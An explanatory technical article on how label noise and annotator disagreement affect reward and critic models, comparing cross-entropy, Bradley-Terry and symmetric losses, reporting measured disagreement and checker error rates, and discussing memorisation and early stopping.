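# How label noise affects reward and critic models: yes-or-no, ranking and graded training targets

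## What do reward and critic models learn from, and how often are the labels wrong?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot's replies. It learns from judgements that people or programs have made about earlier outputs. Developers use its scores to train the AI system or to choose among several of its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use, a language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. "Critic model" is a broader term for any learned model that judges outputs or parts of outputs. Critic models include step-level critics, which score each step of a chain of reasoning (most papers call them process reward models), and value estimators, which predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out.

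The recorded judgements are the model's labels. Some are mistakes, and others concern cases on which careful people disagree. How much this matters depends partly on the form of the label and on the loss, the number training tries to reduce, which is calculated from the gap between the model's score and the label. People often claim that yes-or-no labels make a model overfit unclear cases, meaning that it learns how those cases happened to be labelled, and that labels comparing outputs avoid this.

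*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a clear case and a borderline one. In the clear case, a user wants to move a meeting to 10 AM. One reply does so and the other puts it at 2 PM, and almost any annotator will mark the second as worse. In the borderline case, one reply offers concrete, practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. Both are appropriate, and which is better depends on what the annotator values.

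### Labels and losses

A pointwise label judges one output on its own, for example as acceptable or unacceptable. A pairwise label records which of two outputs is better. A graded label sits on an ordered scale, and it can apply to a single output (helpfulness from 1 to 5) or to a pair (slightly better, much better). The choice often depends on which labels are easiest to collect. Pan and colleagues point out that users produce pointwise labels, such as clicks and likes, in the normal course of using a product, while few users will read two replies to compare them.

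The usual loss for a pointwise label is cross-entropy. Let $s$ be the model's score for an output and let $y$ be 1 if the label is "acceptable" and 0 if not. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability, and the loss is

$$L = -\left[\,y \log \sigma(s) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s))\,\right].$$

For an output labeled "acceptable", the loss is 2.13 at a score of −2, 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at 2. A low loss therefore requires a score on the correct side of a fixed threshold, here zero, and the loss keeps shrinking as the score moves further from the threshold on that side. This kind of loss is an absolute penalty, because it doesn't depend on the scores of other outputs.

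For pairs, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A is preferred to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$. If $w$ is the preferred output and $l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Scores of 5 and 3 give a loss of 0.13, and so do scores of −1 and −3. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the scores rank the two replies without showing whether either is acceptable.

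Both formulas treat the label as correct. If an annotator marks a good reply as unacceptable, cross-entropy pushes its score down towards negative values. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the worse reply's score relative to the better one's when an annotator picks the wrong member of a pair.

### Noise, ambiguity and the flip rate

Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the label the annotation was meant to capture, as when an annotator overlooks the 2 PM in the meeting example. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the right label, and it remains even when no annotator makes a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction between noise, which researchers can remove by fixing mistakes or clarifying the guidelines, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences, which is worth keeping because it is information about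 the task.

The definitions are hard to apply because a single recorded label doesn't show whether it is an error or a legitimate difference of opinion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a test for data that contain both a comparison and a quality level for each reply. If the preferred reply is rated "normal" and the rejected one "good", the labels contradict each other, and the test counts this as an error. If one annotator rates the two replies "good" and "normal" while another rates them "good" and "bad", both put the replies in the same order, and the test counts the difference as legitimate variation. However, real differences of taste can also reverse the order. When the comparison and the levels come from different people, the test may count someone's sincere preference for the empathetic reply as an error.

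Discussion between annotators can also help identify label noise, because disagreements that they resolve by talking are mostly noise. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed on and reached agreement on nearly all of them. Most of the changes (69.3%) were from label 1 to label 0, which suggests that contradictions in a text are easy to miss on first reading.

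Repeated labels give a sharper answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares $D_{\text{diff}}$, the chance that two different annotators give opposite answers to the same question, with $D_{\text{same}}$, the chance that one annotator gives opposite answers on two occasions. The result is

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \tau/2,$$

where $\tau$ measures how far the annotators' settled leanings differ. Suppose half of them always choose A and half always choose B. Then two annotators disagree half the time, no annotator ever disagrees with himself, and the gap is as large as it can be. If all of them toss a coin instead, both quantities are one half and the gap is zero. An ordinary data set with one label per person per question cannot distinguish these two worlds. Nor does settled disagreement have to be random from the model's point of view. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces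 disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not.

The flip rate is the probability that a true label is recorded as its opposite. It comes in three forms.

- It may be the same for all examples. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate an annotator of this kind, who reverses a fixed percentage of preferences whatever the pair.
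- It may differ by class. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses one rate for wrong answers that a checker accepts and another for correct answers that it rejects, and estimates both from a small calibration set.
- It may differ by example. Pan and colleagues write $\mu(x)$ for the chance that a positive label on example $x$ turns negative, and $\nu(x)$ for the reverse.

If $y^*$ is the true label and $y$ the recorded one, the last and most general form gives

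$$P(y=1 \mid x) = (1-\mu(x)-\nu(x))\,P(y^*=1 \mid x) + \nu(x).$$

If 70% of annotators mark a reply as acceptable, it may be plainly acceptable, with annotators missing this 30% of the time ($\mu = 0.3$). Or the labels may be free of error and the right answer itself may be uncertain, at 0.7. The left-hand side is the same in both cases, so Pan and colleagues need a few trusted labels to estimate flip rates. They also treat their own borderline example as noise, assuming that there is a true preference for the practical reply and that annotators deviate from it. Under the definitions above, the example is closer to ambiguity.

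### How often people disagree

Gao and colleagues estimate from figures in earlier work that 20 to 40% of the pairs in alignment data are noisy. One of those figures is that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, are noisy. The primary study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), does not report that error rate. It reports that two human labellers agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner and 63% of the time when ties counted too, which means they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, whom the study describes as more skilled than average crowd workers.

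The rate at which labellers disagree differs from their error rate, even under simple assumptions. If every question had one right answer, and two labellers erred independently at the same rate $e$, they would disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the questions. A disagreement rate of 19% would then imply an error rate of about 11%. If some questions have no right answer, the implied error rate is lower.

More recent figures are in the same region or worse. For *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each example. All three agreed on 39.2% of examples, two of the three on 52.5%, and none on 8.3%. That works out at 57% agreement for two annotators drawn at random, against 25% by chance. Experts do not escape the problem. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts checked whether replies to 101 professional tasks met each item on a list of criteria, and their agreement came to a kappa of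 0.59. (Kappa corrects for lucky agreement: 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect.)

The form of the label affects how much annotators agree, but which form produces more agreement depends on the task. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators judge generated videos in two ways. Agreement was 77.3% (kappa 0.49) when they passed or failed single clips and 54.7% (kappa 0.35) when they compared two. Taken at face value, the kappas imply chance agreement of about 55% for the first task and 30% for the second, so part of the raw gap arises because the comparison offered more possible answers. Agreement was still higher for pass or fail after correcting for chance. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) finds more agreement on comparisons for aesthetic judgements. The correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group consensus ran from 0.78 to 0.92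 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators used the rating scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of extreme scores from 10% to 81%. Comparisons remove the effect of a grader's overall strictness. Strictness probably matters less when the question is whether a clip has a defined defect, which may be why the two studies' results differ.

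*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on why people disagree. It examines two data sets, MultiPref (four annotators for each pair of replies) and HelpSteer2 (three to five), and identifies the pairs on which annotators favoured different replies, excluding those with only ties and slight preferences. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The percentages are higher than the disagreement rate between two annotators would be, because four annotators form six pairings and a conflict in any one of them counts. Agreement between individuals was still low, with weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

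Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the conflicts and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format and underspecified prompts each contributed to at least a fifth of the cases. Errors in the replies, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, appeared in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These percentages are approximate, because three of the researchers sorted the same examples with only moderate agreement (kappa just under 0.6). Still, most of the conflict seems to be about taste or the meaning of the request, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as label noise.

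*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, in a data set of judgements about harm, inconsistency varies smoothly from person to person, with no cluster of bad annotators to remove. Labels also depend on the type of annotator. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from crowd workers and two from screened experts. It finds large differences between the two groups on individual items, which a leaderboard of a few models can hide.

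### How many human labels are actually errors

Few studies try to count label errors directly, and the results depend largely on the method. Two studies of HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, produced very different counts. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and found that the model contradicted 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of summaries. These counts include the reward model's own mistakes. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an automatic audit to flag 450 suspicious pairs among the 8,552 in the HH-RLHF test split, then had a language model judge each one. The model confirmed 191 errors, or 2.2% of the split. After two more language models judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38, or 0.4% of the split. The study did not check the unflagged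 pairs for errors, so these numbers are closer to a lower bound.

Estimates of the label error rate for one collection range from under 1% to 25%. The true rate is somewhere in between. Measuring it would require repeated expert labels on a random sample, which nobody has collected.

Asking the same person twice comes closer to measuring noise than comparing different people does, because taste should not change much in a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of cases. The other 32% includes switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. Participants judged replies to their own queries, some of which drew on their own stored memories, so there are no labels from a second person for comparison. Still, a good part of the apparent disagreement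 between people may come from individuals judging inconsistently.

### How often automatic checkers err

Where a task has a definite answer, developers often replace the annotator with a program. A rule-based checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, a test suite runs generated code, and a language model can judge the answer where rules are too rigid. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checkers and their errors. A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The rates of these two errors are the flip rates for each class, and they are far easier to measure than human error because the task has a definite answer.

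For rule-based mathematics checkers, the survey gives a precision of at least 0.99 (almost everything they accept is correct) and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 (they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers). Both figures come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, who ran three widely used checkers on answers from one strong open model. GPT-4o supplied the true labels, and on a sample of 1,000 its verdicts matched those of two human annotators with a kappa of 0.93. The averages hide a wide spread in recall:

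| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The rejected answers are often correct and differ from the reference only in notation. One checker, for example, rejected 45° where the reference was π/4. Recall also fell when stronger models wrote the answers. Outside mathematics, the problem can be worse than the last column suggests. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct, while a trained model-based checker accepted 78.7%. The accuracy of Gemini's judgments there is unproven, but its mistakes could hardly explain so large a gap.

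Language models that act as checkers tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi take these figures from a study by Cai and colleagues. At these rates, about 71% of the answers that the language model accepts will be right if half of all answers are correct, but only about 38% if a fifth are. Their survey also lists an exception, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions.

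Checks that cover only part of a task also let wrong answers through. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), public test cases for code caught 82 to 91% of wrong answers, constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35 to 56%, and a language model checking solutions to olympiad problems caught 9 to 13%. The language model was nearly always right when it rejected an answer, but it missed so many wrong answers that its approvals are close to worthless as labels.

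The reference material also contains errors. Gupta and Joshi report mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K. Researchers use PRM800K, a collection of judgements on single reasoning steps, to train step-level critics.

### Do errors gather on close cases?

Much of the theory about label noise assumes that it is boundary-consistent, meaning that errors are most common on the most ambiguous examples and become rarer as cases become clearer. Gao and colleagues simulate one annotator with this kind of noise. It picks the worse reply with probability $\sigma(-g/\gamma)$, where $g$ is the true gap in quality and $\gamma$ sets the overall amount of noise. With $\gamma = 1$, the annotator is wrong half the time when the gap is 0, 27% of the time when it is 1, and 5% when it is 3.

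Real annotators show this pattern to some extent. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and human labellers rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in overall win rate between the two chatbots grew. The trend is strong, although it compares a model with people and measures closeness by chatbot rather than by reply. In the test–retest study, people repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, but these rates come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which has people compare research ideas, two annotators gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time but contradicted each other only 10.0% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner, which also fits the pattern.

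Other evidence fits the assumption less well. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators significantly preferred opposite replies in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some annotators might strongly prefer a 350-word answer while others strongly prefer a 50-word answer to the same question, so a pair can look ambiguous from the group's votes even when each annotator finds the choice clear. Likely errors are not all near the boundary either. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorts pairs by how strongly reward models favour the reply that the annotator chose. The lowest tenth seemed to consist mostly of wrong labels, while pairs whose replies barely differ came higher up, around the 30 to 40% mark. This evidence is partly circular, because sorting by conflict between model and label puts the confident conflicts first.

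For automatic checkers, the assumption holds in some cases and fails in others. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that works without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Its flip rate varies by example, but the variation follows difficulty, and a hard problem can still have a definite answer. Rule-based checkers make errors when notation differs. Such a checker rejects 45° every time when it expects π/4, even though the answer is nowhere near the boundary between right and wrong.

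## Why does a yes-or-no classifier overfit unclear cases?

The recorded label of a borderline output depends partly on who judged it, but cross-entropy treats that label as certain. The loss slopes downward until the predicted probability matches the label, so a large network can keep lowering its loss by memorizing these labels one by one.

### The gradient of a hard target

Training changes each score in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at the current score. The derivative of $\log\sigma(s)$ is $1-\sigma(s)$ and that of $\log(1-\sigma(s))$ is $-\sigma(s)$, so the gradient of cross-entropy is

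$$\frac{dL}{ds} = -y\,(1-\sigma(s)) + (1-y)\,\sigma(s) = \sigma(s) - y,$$

the predicted probability minus the label. A hard target is exactly 0 or 1, while $\sigma(s)$ always lies strictly between them, so the gradient never reaches zero at a finite score. For an output with the label "acceptable", it is −0.50 at a score of 0, −0.12 at 2 and −0.018 at 4. The push gets weaker but never stops. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, point out the consequence for a whole data set. If a linear model can classify every example correctly, its cross-entropy has no minimum, because scaling up all the weights lowers every example's loss.

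Most training sets have one label per output, so the model's target is 1 or 0 even when annotators would disagree. If the model is flexible enough, it can lower its cross-entropy loss by pushing each score towards plus or minus infinity. Cross-entropy doesn't force extreme scores, however, when an output has many labels. If 60% of annotators would accept an output, the average gradient over their labels is $\sigma(s) - 0.6$, which is zero at $s = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. For any true probability $p$, the best score is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) lists in a comparison of common losses.

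### Ten borderline outputs

Suppose a training set contains ten near-identical borderline outputs. Annotators accepted six and rejected four, and a new annotator would accept each one with probability 0.6. A model could predict 0.6 for all ten, or it could memorise the labels.

| Prediction | Loss on the training labels | Loss on fresh labels | Fresh labels it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every output | 0.673 | 0.673 | 60% |
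| 0.99 or 0.01, copying each label | 0.010 | 2.22 | 52% |
| 0.999 or 0.001, copying each label | 0.001 | 3.32 | 52% |

If 60% of the labels for a case are "yes", a fresh label contradicts a memorised one with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. At a prediction of 0.99 or 0.01, the loss on each contradicting label is $-\log 0.01 = 4.61$. Compared with predicting 0.6, memorising therefore cuts the training loss to about a seventieth but more than triples the average loss on new labels. The yes-or-no verdicts also get worse, but by much less than the probabilities. Raising the classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the training loss slightly and increases the loss on new labels further.

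The four outputs that score low are also arbitrary, since another round of annotation would have rejected a different four. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) compares this to a lottery that individual cases face even when a model's average accuracy is high. It suggests estimating how ambiguous each prediction is, then abstaining or collecting new labels where the ambiguity is high.

The figure of 0.673 also applies when every case is clear but some labels are wrong. In *Label Noise*, Toner and Storkey (2023) consider yes-or-no data of this kind with a flip rate of 40%. A perfect model that has not seen the recorded labels would have an expected loss of 0.673 on them. They compare this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which nobody can call correctly more than 60% of the time in the long run. Cross-entropy training can still drive the training loss to zero, so a training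 loss far below 0.673 on such data is a sign of memorising.

### What the failure depends on

The bad outcome in the table occurs only with hard targets. If each output had a target of 0.6, the gradient would be zero at a score of 0.41, and training would stop there.

Overfitting also requires that each region of similar outputs has few labels. If ten people judged every output, the average of the ten cross-entropy losses would have the same gradient as a single loss against their mean label, so the hard labels would average to a soft target without any change to the loss. Labels on merely similar outputs have this effect only if the model cannot easily tell the outputs apart, which depends on its capacity. For example, if six of ten similar outputs were labeled yes, a model that had to give all ten the same score would minimize its loss by choosing 0.6.

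Cross-entropy loss has no upper bound. When a score is far on the wrong side of zero, each further unit of score adds about one unit of loss, so confident mistakes on fresh labels produce large losses. The gradient on a contradicted label also stays close to its maximum of 1, however strongly the rest of the data supports the opposite label.

Training on comparisons can also meet all of these conditions. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores is $\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$, which is never zero at a finite gap. Comparison data usually have one hard label per pair, the penalty is just as unbounded, and the networks are the same. If the model could set each gap freely, ten near-identical pairs, with six annotators favouring the first reply and four the second, would produce exactly the table above. Only the fixed threshold is unique to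 absolute penalties, some of which have a bounded loss.

### Noise can mislead a model too simple to memorise

Much of the theory of noise-resistant losses grew out of a different failure. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied linear models trained with convex losses, such as cross-entropy, whose graphs never bend downwards. Their data set has four examples, all truly positive, with two features each: one at $(1, 0)$, one at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ and two at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. A model that uses only the first feature classifies all four correctly. But for any label flip rate above zero and below one half, there is a $\gamma$ at which the weights with the lowest expected loss misclassify two of the four.

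For example, with cross-entropy loss, a flip rate of 10% and $\gamma = 0.01$, the first feature alone could give the three faint examples a score of 1 only if its weight were 100. The clear example would then also score 100, and each flipped copy of it would add a loss of 100. The total loss is lower when the first weight is about 2.3 and the second is about 18.8. The clear example then scores 2.3 and $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ scores 0.96, but the two copies of $(\gamma, -\gamma)$ score −0.16 and are misclassified. The proof explains that the model accepts many errors with small losses to avoid a few with large losses.

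The model has only two weights, and the result holds for the full noisy distribution, so the problem is not memorisation and more data would not fix it. Long and Servedio also proved that neither stopping training early nor limiting the size of the weights prevents it.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) traces the failure in the theorem to the linear model rather than to convex losses, which many later papers had blamed. It shows that decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other richer models learn the right classifier from the same four examples at any flip rate below one half, with the same kind of loss. The analysis assumes that training covers the whole domain, so it doesn't address the problem of having too few labels. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against cross-entropy for a deep reward model, where memorisation is the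 more relevant danger. The theorem may matter more for a critic that consists of a single linear layer trained on top of a frozen network.

### Losses that uniform flips only rescale

A symmetric loss is one whose values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant $C$. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a short proof of why this helps. Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss of a model $f$ on correct labels, and let every label flip with probability $\eta$. A correct label contributes the usual loss, and a flipped one contributes $C$ minus that loss. The expected loss on the noisy labels is therefore

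$$R_\eta(f) = (1-\eta)\,R(f) + \eta\,(C - R(f)) = \eta C + (1-2\eta)\,R(f).$$

When a loss's values for the two labels add up to the same number at every score, and labels are flipped uniformly at a rate $\eta$ below one half, the noisy loss is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. Whichever model is best on clean labels is then also best on noisy ones. Cross-entropy fails this condition, since its two values add up to 1.39 at a score of 0 and to 4.04 at a score of 4. Absolute error, $|y - \sigma(s)|$, satisfies it because $(1-\sigma(s)) + \sigma(s) = 1$ at every score, so uniform flips don't change its best solution.

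The guarantee weakens when the flip rate varies from one example to the next. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best model under noise then has a clean loss of at most $\rho/(1-2\eta_{\max})$, where $\rho$ is the lowest achievable clean loss and $\eta_{\max}$ the highest flip rate. If annotators flip the most ambiguous labels 45% of the time, the bound is ten times $\rho$, which may be no guarantee at all. Boundary-consistent noise is exactly the case in which $\eta_{\max}$ comes close to one half. (When flip rates differ by class, noise can also move the decision threshold.)

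The theorem also concerns expected loss, while memorisation happens on a finite training set. In the ten-output example, a model reaches the lowest possible absolute error on the training set, 0, by copying all ten labels. Ghosh and colleagues extend their result to finite samples, but with an error term that uniform noise multiplies by $1/(1-2\eta)$, which is five when the flip rate $\eta$ is 40%. For a network large enough to memorise its training set, that term is too large for the result to guarantee anything.

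In practice, absolute error protects such a network because a label that contradicts a well-established pattern produces a very small gradient and so has almost no effect on the model. For an output with the label "acceptable", the gradient has size $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ under absolute error and $1-\sigma(s)$ under cross-entropy. If the model has already learned from similar examples to give this output a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 0.0099 under absolute error and 0.99 under cross-entropy.

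### The price of robustness

Absolute error also gives a weak gradient to correctly labelled examples that are hard for the model. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off. Training with cross-entropy is fast because difficult examples get the largest gradients, but mislabelled examples are often difficult, so they get large gradients too. Absolute error resists the wrong labels but trains slowly, and it may underfit, which means it fails to learn real patterns.

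Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that a symmetric loss that never goes below zero cannot be convex. The usual convex choice is the "unhinged" or linear loss, $1 - z$, which can go below zero. Here $z$ is the score when the label is positive and minus the score when it is negative. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) show that for linear models, using this loss amounts to comparing a new example with the average of the training examples, each multiplied by the sign of its label. Uniform flips shrink that average by a factor of $1-2\eta$ without changing its direction, so no decision changes. However, this robustness to noise does not guarantee accuracy. Long and Servedio (2021) give a simple data set on which the loss produces a classifier no better than chance even when every label is correct, though they add that it works reasonably well on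 natural data.

Symmetric losses such as absolute error have a further drawback for reward models. If the true acceptance probability is 0.6, the expected absolute error of predicting $q$ is $0.6(1-q) + 0.4q = 0.6 - 0.2q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, so the model is trained to treat a 60% majority as certain. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove more generally that the true probability cannot be recovered from the best solution of a symmetric loss. Losing the probability is harmless if the model only has to give a verdict and the labels contain mistakes about clear cases. But if the cases are ambiguous and the scores will guide training, a reply that 60% of people accept gets the same top score as one that 99% accept.

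Most practical proposals are compromises. Generalised cross-entropy uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the recorded label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and equals absolute error at $q = 1$. At $q = 0.5$, the loss on a single label cannot exceed 2. The best setting depends on how noisy the data are, which developers rarely know, so Kurucu and colleagues let the training process adjust a similar setting. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for turning an ordinary loss into a symmetric one, applies it to generalised cross-entropy, and reports promising results on both artificial and natural label noise. Losses such as CleanRM's instead correct for estimated flip rates.

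### What networks do with noisy labels

In 2017 several groups tested whether deep networks memorise, and one tried to fit networks to random labels on the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Toner and Storkey cite other work from that year to support the conclusion that a classifier trained with cross-entropy eventually fits every label in its training set, including the wrong ones.

Ghosh and colleagues ran their comparison in the same period. They flipped training labels at random and measured accuracy on clean test sets, averaging six runs. Their datasets included IMDb, which has film reviews labelled positive or negative, and RCV1, which has news stories on 50 topics.

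| Data set | Flip rate | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0% | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| IMDb | 15% | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.850 |
| IMDb | 30% | 0.647 | 0.651 | 0.735 |
| RCV1 | 0% | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.873 |
| RCV1 | 30% | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.869 |
| RCV1 | 60% | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.864 |

Randomly reversing 15% or 30% of the predictions of the model trained on clean labels would give an accuracy of 0.767 or 0.652, very close to the measured values for cross-entropy on IMDb. The network seems to have reproduced the label noise in its predictions on new reviews. Absolute error avoided most of that drop in accuracy at a flip rate of 15% and much less of it at 30%. On RCV1, it scored four points lower than cross-entropy with clean labels and was still slightly behind at 30%. Squared error, which is bounded but not symmetric, did best on RCV1 under noise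 but gave no real benefit on IMDb, so a developer could not have predicted the best loss from theory alone.

Recent evidence from a safety classifier is much more favourable to cross-entropy. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a network with 395 million parameters to detect harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, using 127,465 examples with yes-or-no labels. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.0 with the original labels, 82.2 with 10% of them flipped and 80.6 with 30% flipped. A smaller network of another type fell from 80.0 to 75.4. Each noise level was run only once, but flipping 30% of the labels lowered the score by about 2.5 points here and 23 points on IMDb, a difference far too large to be chance. Na's network had already been trained on a large body of text and saw each labelled example only once, so it had little chance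 to memorise individual labels.

Na also tried robust alternatives on the original labels, but they did not improve the score. Label smoothing, which replaces targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values, scored 82.9, the same as plain cross-entropy, and generalised cross-entropy scored 81.8. The comparison did not include the flipped labels, where a robust loss would have been more useful.

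Na flipped labels uniformly, but real errors on unclear cases may follow a pattern. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on another safety classifier, reviews the classifier's failures on public benchmarks and sorts them into real errors, wrong benchmark labels and ambiguous cases. It concludes that annotators tend to call borderline content harmful. The developers judged the labels by their own written rules, so their count of wrong labels may favour their model. If this tendency is real, a classifier trained on such labels would learn a boundary that is too strict, and neither a symmetric loss nor less memorisation would remove that systematic error.

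*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) is the most direct study of memorisation in reward models trained on comparisons. The researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and absent from the other five. They measured memorisation as how much more probability the model gave to the human's choice when the pair was in its training data than when it was not. They did this for two collections, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000).

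Verhoeven and colleagues found more memorisation on pairs with a large preference margin, whereas the ten-output example alone would lead us to expect the most on pairs with a small or disputed preference. The model did better on pairs it had trained on as the margin grew, but the margin made little difference to its performance on unseen pairs. In PRISM, replies on divisive political topics, where users disagree about which is better, fell in the middle on both measures. The models were moderately unsure about those pairs whether or not they had seen them.

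The PRISM result follows partly from the training loss, which used the margin directly, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the loss did not. The estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs, and the results show association, not cause. One possible explanation is that disputed topics come up many times with opposite labels, whose effects on the same weights cancel out. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which may leave less room to fit isolated exceptions. In either case, the conditions of few labels per region and ample capacity would hold only weakly.

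### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model has memorised much. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, because the gradients from examples that share a pattern add up, while a wrong label on one output contributes only its own gradient. Na attributes the robustness of single-pass training to this effect, which earlier work calls early learning. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved in 2020 that gradient descent with early stopping is robust to label noise in overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites their paper as one of the foundations for work on noisy preferences.

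Extreme scores also take many training steps to reach. A score that started at zero and moved freely under the cross-entropy gradient would need about ten times as many steps to reach a probability of 0.999 as to reach 0.99. Limiting the number of steps therefore limits how extreme the scores become, although a large learning rate can undo this.

To decide when to stop training, developers track the loss on held-out examples. This works even if the held-out labels are as noisy as the training labels, because memorising the training labels doesn't help a model predict them. In the ten-output example, the held-out loss would rise from 0.673 to 2.22 while accuracy fell only from 60% to 52%, so overfitting is easier to see in the loss. Toner and Storkey propose a related method that needs only an estimate of the average flip rate. They calculate the lowest average loss that a model could reach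 without memorising labels, and use it as a floor. When the loss on a batch of examples drops below the floor, training runs in reverse until the loss rises again. Because the floor applies to the batch average, it limits how much the model memorises overall but doesn't control which labels it memorises.

Developers of reward models use early stopping, including when they train on comparisons. The technical report *Command A* (2025) describes a Bradley-Terry reward model whose performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, which the developers attributed to memorisation. They limited the first stage of training, on about 4 million samples, to one pass. The model was trained on comparisons with soft targets, so neither was enough to prevent the problem. Performance doesn't always collapse after the first pass, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training a reward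 model on graded comparisons for five passes with half the labels replaced at random. Its average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.757, against 0.843 with the original labels. The two reports differ in data, loss and model size, so they don't show how many passes are safe.

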